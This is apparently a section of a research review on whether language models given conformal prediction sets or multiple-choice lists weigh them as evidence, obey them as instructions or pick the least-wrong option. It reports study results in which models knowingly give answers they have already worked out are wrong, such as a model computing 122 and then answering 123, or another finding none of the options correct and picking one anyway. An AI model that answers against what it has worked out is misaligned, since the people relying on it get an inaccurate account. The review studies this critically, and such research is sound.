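If following the sets is sound, it should make answers more accurate, and it did in all four of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the basic (marginal) sets, next to two simple alternatives: always giving the classifier's top label, and picking a label from the set at random, as one of the simulated decision-makers in Ding and colleagues' study does.

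| Task | Model without set | Model with set | Classifier's top label | Random pick from set (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET (photographs) | 74.0 | 76.9 | 70.0 | 47 |
| BiosBias (biographies) | 79.0 | 80.7 | 78.9 | 67 |
| RAVDESS (speech) | 21.1 | 44.3 | 70.3 | 56 |
| ACSIncome (census) | 14.7 | 20.4 | 31.0 | 18 |

The estimates in the last column come from the coverage, the average set size and the share of sets with one label. They assume that short and long sets have the same coverage.

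The photograph and biography tasks give the best support for this view. In both, the model with the set did better than either the model or the classifier alone, so it must have combined information from the two. The gains were small, under three points each.

In the speech task, accuracy more than doubled to 44%, but it stayed 26 points below that of the classifier's top label. That comparison is a little unfair, since the set doesn't show which label the classifier ranked first, but a random pick from the set would have been right about 56% of the time. Even if every set that missed the correct label had contained only one label, the figure would be at least 52%, provided no set was empty. The model was right to stay inside the set, since its answers from outside were never correct in this task, but it chose badly among the labels. About 39% of the speech sets had a single label, which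 left nothing to choose. On the rest, the model seems to have done worse than a random pick, perhaps because it favours certain emotions regardless of the audio.

In the census task, the model given the set was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Narrowing ten brackets to about five raises the accuracy of random guessing from 10% to about 18%, which is a larger gain than the model made.

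A model as weak as these two has little evidence of its own, so it makes sense for it to follow the list closely. But the accuracy gains don't show that the model weighed the list against that evidence, because a program that ignored the recording and picked from the list at random would have gained even more in the speech task.

### Deleting the options outside the set

A stricter approach gives the model no chance to leave the set. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, call theirs conformal revision of questions. It works on multiple-choice questions:

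1. The model reads the question with all its options and gives each option letter a probability. The most probable one is its first answer.
2. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set, with a target coverage of 95%.
3. If the set is empty, has one option or has all of them, the first answer stands.
4. Otherwise, a new prompt asks the same question with only the options in the set, relettered from "a". The most probable letter is the final answer.

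The idea comes from the advice students get to cross out options they know are wrong. In a preliminary test on questions with 15 options, the accuracy of three models rose almost steadily as more wrong options were removed at random.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-4k-mini-Instruct and a version of Gemma-2-9B, all fairly small open models. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ToolAlpaca (choosing the right software tool for a request). Each dataset had versions with 4, 10 and 15 options, giving 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options.

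Accuracy rose in 18 of the 27 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in eight. Nine of the gains were statistically significant and none of the losses were. The largest gain was 6.4 points, for Llama-3 choosing among 15 tools. With four options, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8, and none was significant. Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a small network to produce scores that give shorter sets. With those scores, accuracy rose in 23 combinations, 13 of them significantly, and fell in three.

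They suggest that the small losses could occur because the procedure sometimes deletes the right option, but that can't be the reason when the sets come from the model's own probabilities. The model's first answer is its most probable option, and every non-empty set contains that option. So if the procedure deletes the right option, the first answer was already wrong. Every loss must come from the model changing a right answer when it sees the shorter question.

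Because of the same fact, these gains are only limited evidence about prediction sets from a separate classifier. The second answer is better because there are fewer wrong options to distract the model, not because of new evidence, since the set contains nothing that the model didn't already know. Some of the benefit in Liu and colleagues' tasks may also come from reduced distraction, although their prompts still showed all the labels.

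One smaller experiment did use outside information. GPT-4 wrote database queries, and a separate scoring method selected which tables to describe in the prompt. This cut the average number of tables from 7.3 to 2.7 and kept every table the query needed in 92% of cases. GPT-4 was right on 32.5% of 200 questions, compared with 32.0% when the prompt described all the tables, a difference of one question. The cost fell by 45%.

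Short sets also contained the correct answer less often than the average coverage suggests. For Gemma-2 on exam questions with 15 options, coverage was 94.6% overall, but 82.4% for sets with one option and only 69.0% for sets with two. The overall figure was high largely because 42% of the sets contained all 15 options and so had to include the correct answer. A short set looks confident, so a model given only the average coverage would rely on it too much.

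Vishwakarma and colleagues' analysis also shows when a strict limit pays. Anyone who must choose from the set gets every missed case wrong, so

accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered cases

Limiting a model's answers to the set improves accuracy only if the model's accuracy on covered cases, where the set contains the right answer, exceeds its unaided accuracy divided by coverage. For GPT-4o-mini on biographies, unaided accuracy is 79.0% and coverage is 89.5%, so accuracy on covered cases must exceed about 88%. A model that was right 95% of the time alone would do worse if limited to these sets, because its accuracy could not exceed 89.5%. If following the set is sound use of evidence, better models should therefore follow the same sets less.

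### Making people choose from the set

A similar argument supports requiring people to answer from the set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that places this requirement on experts. Most decision aids help only if people can tell when to trust them, which is hard. People who must answer from the set don't need this skill, and the designer controls how often the set leaves out the right answer by choosing the coverage. Higher coverage makes these omissions rarer but the sets longer.

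Their evidence came from simulations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, then tested the idea on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers when labelling natural images. In the strict version, people could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, the system encouraged them to do so but accepted any other label. People were more accurate with the strict version.

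*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a reason. When people were free to choose outside the set, they were right less often in cases where it omitted the correct answer than they were wrong in cases where it included it. Comparing these counts overstates the benefit of restricting people to the set, because some of the wrong answers must have come from inside the set, and the restriction wouldn't prevent those. The difference in accuracy between the restricted and unrestricted versions is more direct evidence.

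Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend the approach with a method that selects which members of a team should label an image and drops anyone whose first answer is outside the set. In simulations based on real people's answers, the method beat picking team members at random.

So an adoption rate of 100% can be better than a lower one that people choose. This favours the models, because their adoption rates are close to those of a strict system even though the prompts allow any label. But the argument depends on people being bad at deciding when to choose a label outside the set. GPT-4o-mini rarely chose a label outside the biography sets, but it was right 77% of the time when it did, so restricting it to the set would have lowered its accuracy on those cases.

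### Counterfactual harm

A strict limit can raise average accuracy while hurting people on cases they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define the harm in one case as

max(0, *R*(alone) − *R*(with set))

where *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The harm is 1 if the person is right alone but would be wrong with the set, and 0 otherwise. Gains on other cases don't cancel it out. This matters in medicine, for example, where a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis because of the system isn't compensated by another patient's better one.

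Nobody can observe the same person answering the same case afresh in both conditions, so Straitouri and colleagues assume that a person who picks the right label from a longer list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still included it. Under this assumption, strictly limiting people to the set does harm only when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the right label. Researchers can count those cases from unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

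No experiment can check that assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done, but an experiment can check the weaker assumption that, on any given case, people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. Under this weaker assumption, the count is only a minimum, since some people might do worse with the shorter list while others do better. The maximum adds all the cases in which the person is wrong alone and the set contains the right label. Straitouri and colleagues use these results to find sets that keep average harm below a chosen limit. In data from two human-subject studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

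The same count applies to a model that always follows the set. If GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on the biographies were unrelated to the classifier's, then on about 8% of all biographies the set would omit the right label but the model would answer correctly without the set. By always following the set, it would get all of these wrong. If the mistakes overlap, the figure is lower. The model's average gain of 1.7 points could therefore be, say, five points gained and more than three lost.

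Language models may not satisfy even the weaker assumption. On the four-option exam questions that Vishwakarma and colleagues' procedure cut to two options, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.9%. As explained above, the deleted options can't account for the fall, so the model did worse with a shorter list that still contained the right answer. This could be noise, because the model's overall loss on the four-option questions was not statistically significant.

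### When the prompt doesn't say how reliable the set is

The odds calculation needs the coverage, and three of Liu and colleagues' four prompts don't give it. Suppose the biography sets had the same average size of 1.68 but different coverage. The factor in favour of a listed label would change a great deal:

| Coverage | Odds factor for a listed label over an unlisted one |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 11 |
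| 90% | about 95 |
| 99% | about 1,200 |

When the prompt doesn't state the coverage, a model could reasonably treat a list described as "more likely to be correct" as fairly reliable, and perhaps the short lists encourage this. But that assumption is weak justification for 98% adoption for men's biographies. People in the human trials had much better grounds for trusting the sets because they had practice and feedback.

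If models follow sets because the sets are good evidence, they should follow them less when the prompt states a lower coverage. They should also sometimes reject a set with a stated coverage of 90% if it is full of labels that plainly don't fit. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test either prediction, because they never vary the set's stated reliability. If models followed sets just as often when the stated coverage was 60%, or when random labels were falsely described as having 90% coverage, sound use of evidence couldn't explain it.

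## The view that models obey the list as an instruction

A model that followed bad sets as readily as good ones might be obeying the set as an instruction. On this view, training a model to be helpful teaches it to treat a list in the prompt as the permitted answers, so it picks one even when it could detect that none fits. Liu and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe the models in their experiments as closely following the prompt.

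However, their prompts only describe the labels in the set as more likely and never instruct the model to choose one of them. So the view is correct only if models treat this description as an instruction.

If models obey the list as an instruction, changing the wording around it should change their answers a lot. They should also follow a list even when they could work out that it is wrong.

### Two wrong options

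Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions with two options, both wrong. A typical one asks for 59 + 63, offers 117 and 123, and adds "Respond solely with A or B". There were three conditions:

- **Easy:** the prompt warns that the answer may not be in the options.
- **Standard:** the prompt gives no hint.
- **Hard:** the prompt adds "You must choose exactly one option."

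A model scored a point if it objected that neither option was right, or if it gave the correct answer anyway. In a control version, one of the two options was right. Most of the published scores are for adding numbers of one to three digits, but Góral and colleagues also used 400 exam questions and 200 medical questions.

| Model | Easy (%) | Standard (%) | Hard (%) | Control: picked the right option (%) |
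|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 58 | 14 | 93 |
| o1-mini | 39 | 41.8 | 18.2 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 60 | 50 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |

GPT-4o picked the right answer whenever it was on the list and almost never objected when it was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved the same way without the warning, but objected 99% of the time with it. Results on the exam questions were similar, and models were no more careful with the medical questions, where a wrong answer could matter.

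Results from the hard condition, in which the prompt explicitly orders the model to choose, fit the view less well. If models simply obey, the order should lower their scores. Of the 21 models with scores for the additions, seven scored lower than in the standard condition, but five scored higher and nine scored the same (most of those at zero). Llama 3.1 405B objected more than twice as often in the hard condition as in the standard one. Perhaps the order made it check the options more closely, though this is a guess.

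Although GPT-4o accepted wrong sums, it often overrode the same kind of instruction when the options were dangerous. In a smaller test of 50 questions, it refused both options 88% of the time in the standard condition and 68% in the hard one. One question asked how to use household bleach, and one of the options was to mix it with ammonia.

### What training changes

A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, and preference training pushes it towards replies that people rate more highly. If helpfulness training causes obedience, scores should fall along the way. These are the scores in the standard condition:

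| Model family | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned only (%) | After preference training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | – | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80 | – | 39 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99 | – | 16 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92 | 12 | 100 |

The Qwen models fit this view. In DeepSeekMath, instruction tuning made performance worse and preference training more than reversed the loss, so preference training doesn't always make models more obedient. The exam questions were another exception, because the tuned Qwen2.5-14B did better on them than its base version.

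The comparison with base models is also imperfect, because some of the gap between base and tuned models probably comes from differences in how well they follow the required format. Asked for 59 + 63, the base Qwen2-Math model wrote that the answer was 122 and wasn't among the options, then invented more questions and answered those too, although the prompt instructed it to reply only with a letter. Because the score gives credit for stating the true answer, a model that ignores the format and just does the sum can score well without evaluating the options.

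Góral and colleagues suspect that the habit of choosing a listed option even when none is right comes from people. They gave 50 volunteers a 30-question arithmetic quiz that included three trick questions with no right option. Participants typed their answers, so they could object, and some did. Fourteen accepted a wrong option on all three trick questions. The other reported results are questionable. The paper gives an average of 2.02 trick questions spotted out of three, but it also reports that 14 people spotted none and 15 spotted two, so the average can't be above 1.86. The reported figure of over 80% of people who struggled seems to include everyone without a perfect score on the whole quiz.

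They also checked 50 maths examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and found that over 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. One reviewer had preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. Meta, by contrast, let its reviewers write their own answer when neither reply was good enough, which might be why the larger Llama models object more often. But Llama 3.1 8B did not object in any condition. And training on wrong answers could teach a model bad arithmetic without teaching it to accept whatever is on a list.

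A more recent comparison found that tuning had the opposite effect. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, put a false statement in the prompt, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether models with 3 to 4 billion parameters followed it or their own knowledge. Base models followed a one-sentence falsehood 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for their instruction-tuned versions. When the same falsehood came in a coherent passage with supporting detail, the difference nearly disappeared, and even the tuned models followed it at least 88% of the time.

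Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words. Mostly the same heads resolved the conflict before and after tuning, but their influence differed. Switching off just five of them in the base Gemma model lowered the share of prompts where it followed the falsehood by 83 percentage points.

The two sets of results can both be right, because Góral and colleagues' prompts contain an instruction, whereas the false statement about Messi is only a claim. Tuning may make models more likely to follow instructions and less likely to accept claims that come without one. Describing a prediction set as "more likely to be correct" is also only a claim, so this effect of tuning would count against obedience as the explanation for high adoption.

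Training models to reason before answering doesn't reliably help either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, such as ones with false premises, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average.

### Model size in the two-option test

Góral and colleagues conclude that larger models object more, and the Llama 3.1 scores in the easy and hard conditions rise with each increase in model size. But in the standard condition they rise from 0% at 8B to 60% at 70B, then fall to 42.5% at 405B. The 405B model ran on a different hosting service from the other two, which could have affected its replies.

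The dip may be specific to one wording. Góral and colleagues tried six versions of the instruction to reply with A or B, such as "Pick A or B as the only answer", and the 405B model averaged 80.2% across them. If the original wording is one of the six, the model averaged about 88% on the other five. They didn't test the 70B model on these versions, so it's unclear whether it would still score higher than the 405B model.

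Among the Qwen2.5 models, the base version's score rose from 40.9% at 7B to 80% at 14B, and the tuned version's from 0% to 39%. Góral and colleagues report further gains at 32B, but they list the tuned 32B model among those that follow instructions without questioning them, so the gains are presumably for the base version. Sums with two options are thin evidence on whether larger models rely less on lists in general.

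### How far wording moves the answers

The six versions of the instruction all mean the same thing, so a model that follows it should score about the same on each. Claude 3 Haiku's score barely changed, averaging 0.8% against 0% with the original wording. Qwen2-Math-7B's fell from 98% to 82.3%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.07% to 14.9%. GPT-4o mini's starting score is hard to reconcile with its 58% in the main results, even given that this test used only two-digit sums.

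Removing the instruction altogether had a much larger effect. In one comparison, the score rose from 9% to 84% in the standard condition and from 0% to 95% in the hard one, where the prompt still contained the order to choose exactly one option. The restriction on the form of the reply seems to have been the main cause of the low scores, since a model that may only write "A" or "B" cannot object without breaking a rule.

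A model given a prediction set can disagree with it and still obey every instruction in the prompt. The biography prompt restricts the form of the reply, but "dentist" is still a valid reply when the set is "surgeon, physician". The scores with two wrong options therefore probably overstate how much obedience matters with prediction sets.

Newer models still respond strongly to wording. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from ten-option maths questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt said that a right answer would score four points, a wrong answer minus one and abstaining zero. They dropped questions where another option could pass as correct, which left 1,118. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option, counting only questions it had answered correctly three times out of three with the right option present.

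| Model | Scoring rule only (%) | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" (%) | "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |

Even with the most explicit instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% of the time. Kim and Jung also reused Góral and colleagues' exam questions, leaving three wrong options to choose from. GPT-5-mini chose one of them in 42.2% of the cases it had reliably solved before, though wrong options outside maths are more often partly right.

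Changing the size of the penalty did almost nothing. If a model thinks an option has probability *p* of being right and the penalty is *c* points, choosing it earns 4*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which beats abstaining only if

*p* > *c* / (4 + *c*)

The threshold is 11% for a half-point penalty and 33% for a two-point one. A model that was unsure about an option should therefore abstain more often as the penalty grows, but the rates of wrong choices never moved by more than 1.5 points. Adding a sentence about what to do when no option is right had far more effect than quadrupling the penalty. This roughly fits a model that follows instructions better than it weighs odds, but it also fits a model that is certain, rightly or wrongly, about each option.

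The option to abstain also needs careful wording. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that how often models abstain depends heavily on how the prompt phrases this option.

The wording of the instruction also affects how often models follow a single false statement in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a false sentence about a fact such as who directed a film. The models followed it almost every time when told to answer "Based ONLY on document", but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

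This is a large effect, but the same study has a result that obedience doesn't explain. With no instruction at all, only the false sentence and then the question, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. Nothing had ordered them to. (This also sits badly with the scepticism that Pandere and colleagues found in small tuned models. The models, questions and prompts all differ, so it's hard to say why.)

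A more general problem with attributing these effects to obedience is that the warning "The answer may not be in the options" gives the model information as well as permission to object. Someone sitting an exam can fairly assume that one of the options is right until told otherwise. A model that used evidence well would therefore change its answers after the warning, as an obedient model would.

### Whether models can tell that the list is wrong

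The clearest cases of models following a list over their own correct answers come from written reasoning. When Góral and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku to work through 59 + 63 step by step, it calculated 122 and then gave the answer as B, 123. In one of Kim and Jung's examples, GPT-5-mini correctly found that the answer to a problem about graphs was 3 and noted that 3 wasn't an option. It then brought up a related problem whose answer is 6 and wrote "Given the provided choices, the intended answer must be 6".

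GPT-5-mini obeyed in an unusual sense, because it followed its interpretation of what the questioner meant instead of the prompt's explicit instruction. The prompt had told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct, and it had just established that none was.

Such cases are exceptions, because written reasoning usually helps. Góral and colleagues report improvements of more than 85% from it, and Kim and Jung found that some models did far worse without it. When the prompt prohibited explanations, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 69.5% of the questions it had reliably solved, up from 13.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 27.6% to 58.4%. GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. The set of reliably solved questions differs between the two conditions, and without reasoning it will include some lucky guesses, but probably too few to explain increases this large.

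This matters for prediction sets because Liu and colleagues' prompts also prohibit explanations. A model that replies at once with "surgeon" may never have worked out that the person is a dentist. If so, it could follow the set because it failed to check the answer, without deferring to the prompt.

Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers with random nouns, so a model might have to choose between "elephant" and "rocket" as the answer to a sum. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B refused every time. This is the best evidence that a model may simply obey the list, because it's hard to see how GPT-4o mini could have mistaken a noun for the sum of two numbers, and no noun is closer to the answer than another. Liu and colleagues used the same model for the biographies. But here too the prompt required A or B, while the biography prompt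 leaves eight or nine sensible alternatives open.

Models can also answer against their own better judgement when there is no list. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that studied prediction sets) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that lacked necessary information or made no sense. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, and they did so for between 17% and 54% of them. The researchers then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Models replied "I don't know" at one or more interruptions on over half of the problems where they had reasoned in circles until they ran out of space.

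The interrupted models were also asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explained it correctly. This is weak evidence that they had noticed the flaw themselves, because the question reveals that there is one and an obedient model would then look for it. A better test used a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy in telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones was usually above 80%. The models therefore often had the information internally but didn't use it in their answers. Since they were explicitly allowed to give up, their failure to do so looks more like a habit of answering than obedience to the prompt.

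A medical study fits the view better. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five leading models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models complied up to 100% of the time, although they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. Prompts that allowed refusal and stressed recalling the facts, together with further training on illogical requests, brought the rejection rate close to 100%. The published version attributes the compliance to too much emphasis on helpfulness.

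### Prompts that fail to change the answer

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that better prompts left most of the models' mistakes uncorrected. If models did whatever a prompt suggested, better prompts would fix most of them. Nine models, mostly from 2024, judged whether online comments were toxic, first with only the name of the task and then with the dataset's definition, worked examples or an automatically improved prompt. These additions corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, and 20.8% of those where the model had been more than 90% confident in its wrong answer. A three-step sequence that ended with an explicit request to reconsider corrected no more than 18.7%.

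Yet the same models did follow wrong definitions. Casanova and colleagues sometimes swapped in a definition from another dataset, such as one that counts only attacks on people's race, religion or gender. The models called too few comments toxic under narrow definitions and too many under most broad ones, while their stated confidence hardly changed. Mistral Small was the easiest model both to correct and to mislead. One borrowed definition fixed 73.7% of its errors, but it also changed up to 21% of its right answers to wrong ones, the highest rate of any model.

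This rules out the crudest version of the obedience view, in which anything in the prompt overrides the model's own judgement. It is weaker evidence about prediction sets, because a prediction set names the answers, whereas a definition leaves the model to judge each comment for itself. A model can therefore accept the definition completely and still get the comment wrong. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the datasets, and a model would have been right to keep its answer in those cases.

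### Varying only the wording of the set

Liu and colleagues never change only the wording of the prediction set. Their audio prompt words it differently, but they also use that prompt with a different task and model.

A direct test would use the same biographies and prediction sets but describe each set in three ways, as labels that are "more likely to be correct", as labels to "choose from", and as a list that "may be wrong". Every version should state the coverage and repeat that all ten occupations are valid answers. Otherwise "may be wrong" would also be evidence that the set is less reliable, and a model that used evidence well would react to it.

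Frequent use of the list with "choose from" would show little by itself, since the prompt asks for it. Comparing the other two wordings is more useful. When the prompt states the coverage, "more likely to be correct" and "may be wrong" are both true of the same list, so a model that relied on the evidence should give much the same answers to both. If "more likely" instead produced the same answers as "choose from", and "may be wrong" produced many more answers outside the list, the model would be treating the description of the list as an instruction.

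Only cases where the model's unaided answer lies outside the set can show clearly whether it obeys the list as an instruction. Based on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy and the coverage and size of the sets, at most about 27% of the 2,000 biographies, or 540, are such cases. There would be fewer if the model finds the same biographies hard as the classifier does. At the price Liu and colleagues paid, running all three versions five times would cost about 41 cents.

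## The view that models pick the best option on offer

A model can choose from a prediction set that omits the correct answer even if it doesn't treat the set as an instruction. Suppose the set for a dentist's biography is "surgeon, physician". A model that only compares the two labels with each other, without checking whether either fits well enough, will answer "surgeon" because it fits the biography better.

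If models were merely following instructions, permission to refuse should remove most of the over-reliance, whereas a model that only compares options should keep choosing wrong ones even with that permission.

In the strict form of this view, a model always returns the best option it is given, so it would call the dentist a painter if the list were "painter, journalist". In a milder form, the model rejects labels that fit very badly but too easily accepts labels that are close but wrong.

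### Wrong options that models also accept

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, proposed that in multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), a model may choose the right answer without identifying it as the only right one. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on general and medical exam questions. In most tests, they used only questions the model had answered correctly whatever the order of the options, which removes most lucky guesses.

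They first turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On the general questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, even though it could pick the right answer every time when given all four options together. Some of the wrong options may have been accepted just because the models tend to answer "yes".

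Four more experiments tested the hypothesis, and they vary a lot in strength.

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with meaningless text and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33%. On the rest, they chose a wrong option, although they had reliably identified the right one. The test excluded the open models, which struggled to follow the instruction.

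Another experiment compared the models' confidence in the right option with their confidence in the most tempting wrong one. In the four open models, confidence in the wrong option was 84% to 99% as high as confidence in the right one. However, the average for wrong options includes only those that the model had accepted as true, so the two figures were bound to be close.

For the other two experiments, Wang and colleagues used questions that the models had got wrong. When asked to select every option that seemed correct, the models included the right option 79% to 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the right option as correct, but less so than their first choice. The results for Llama 2 13B don't fit this conclusion, because it selected the right option on 93% of the general questions and its original choice on only 68%. The figures also mean little without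 the number of options selected, because a model that selected all four would always include the right one.

Finally, they replaced each model's wrong choice with meaningless text, and the models then chose the right option 31% to 58% of the time. A random guess among the three remaining real options would have been right 33% of the time, so the results at the lower end give no sign that the right answer was the model's second choice.

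### Taking the right label out of a classification task

In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the right label from three tasks. One had four-option questions about children's stories. Another was to match a short customer query to one of 77 intents used by a bank, such as "card payment not recognised". The hardest was to pick the equation missing from a scientific paper, with wrong options written by GPT-4.

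After removing the right label, they used three prompts. One added "none-of-them" to the options, another allowed this reply in the instructions, and the last didn't mention it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two strongest models. (The paper calls the first one GPT-4, but the version was GPT-4o.)

| Task | Who answered | Right label listed | "None" as an option | "None" in the instructions | "None" not mentioned |
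|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| Stories | Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Stories | People | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| Bank queries | GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Bank queries | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Equations | GPT-4o | 44.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Equations | Claude 3 Opus | 55.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 0.0 |

On the stories, GPT-4o recovered about two-thirds of what it had lost when the prompt allowed it to refuse. Obedience or a reasonable assumption that a test question has an answer could explain that part, but not the remaining third. Claude 3 Opus hardly benefited from permission to refuse, though the scoring may have put it at a disadvantage. When the prompt offered "none", Xu and colleagues accepted only that reply, but when it did not, they also gave credit for naming the missing answer.

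The human scores come from only four people, who each answered 25 questions per prompt. People who supplied the missing answer just wrote it down, but the models tended to label theirs with a letter, as if it had been on the list. For example, GPT-4o would label its own answer "D" when the list ended at C.

Of the three tasks, the bank queries are the closest to the prediction-set experiments. The answer to a story question is in the story, so if the text calls a character Rick and the options are Bob, James and Stephanie, the model can detect that the right option is missing. A bank query doesn't contain its answer, because the intents are categories that somebody drew up for the bank, and the only way to classify a query is to compare it with the labels. Choosing an occupation or an emotion from a fixed list is similar, though "dentist" is a more natural category than most bank intents.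 The comparison is weaker for list length, because the bank list still had 76 labels after the removal, while the average biography set has fewer than two, which are much easier to check.

The near-zero scores on bank queries also exaggerate the failure, because the intents overlap. If a customer reports an unauthorised payment and the label for unrecognised card payments is gone, the label for a compromised card is a sensible choice. GPT-4o chose another label for 31% of the queries even when the right one was there, so removing the right label didn't remove its first choice in those cases. Even if half of the remaining 69% had a defensible second label, it should have answered "none" for about 35% of all queries, far above the observed 6%. There are no human scores for this task, so we don't know how often people would have chosen a related label.

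*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports low scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions too. The researchers removed the right option from 150 questions and explained in the prompt that there might be no suitable option. GPT-4o recognised that no option was suitable 28.7% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 18.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 7.3%. When the prompt named the possible verdicts without explaining them, all three scored below 5%. Claude's result is hard to interpret, because under the fuller prompt it also got only 12.7% of the unaltered questions right.

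### "None of the above" as the right answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a larger test with 28 models. They took exam questions in 56 subjects and replaced the right option with "None of the above", which then became the correct answer. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Their average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

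Models do sometimes choose "none of the above", including when they shouldn't, even though it is seldom the right answer in exams. Tam and colleagues also put the phrase in place of a wrong option, and average accuracy fell to 67.4%. If models simply avoided the phrase, the questions should have become easier, because they had fewer real alternatives.

Some questions had a defensible second answer. If "a fetus" is missing from the options for a question about stages of development, "an embryo" is a reasonable reply. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, but they sorted them with GPT-4o, which matched human judgement on only 72% of a sample of 200.

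People have the same difficulty to some extent. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell by about a third, from 61% to 42%, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The models' scores fell by about half, though the exams were different. Tam and colleagues also point to eyewitnesses, who tend to identify someone even when they shouldn't.

Accuracy fell by roughly 15% to 20% in mathematics but far more in business ethics, where the paper gives 48% in one place and 66% in another. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model works out the answer to a maths problem before looking for it in the list, but has to compare the options in ethics. This fits the bank queries, where the model also had no answer of its own to look for.

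They then trained Llama 3 8B on questions of this kind. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, but its accuracy when the phrase was a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing the phrase more often, whether or not it was right. The average of the two scores still rose by ten points, so the model had also learned something about when to choose it.

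### Recalculating until the result fits

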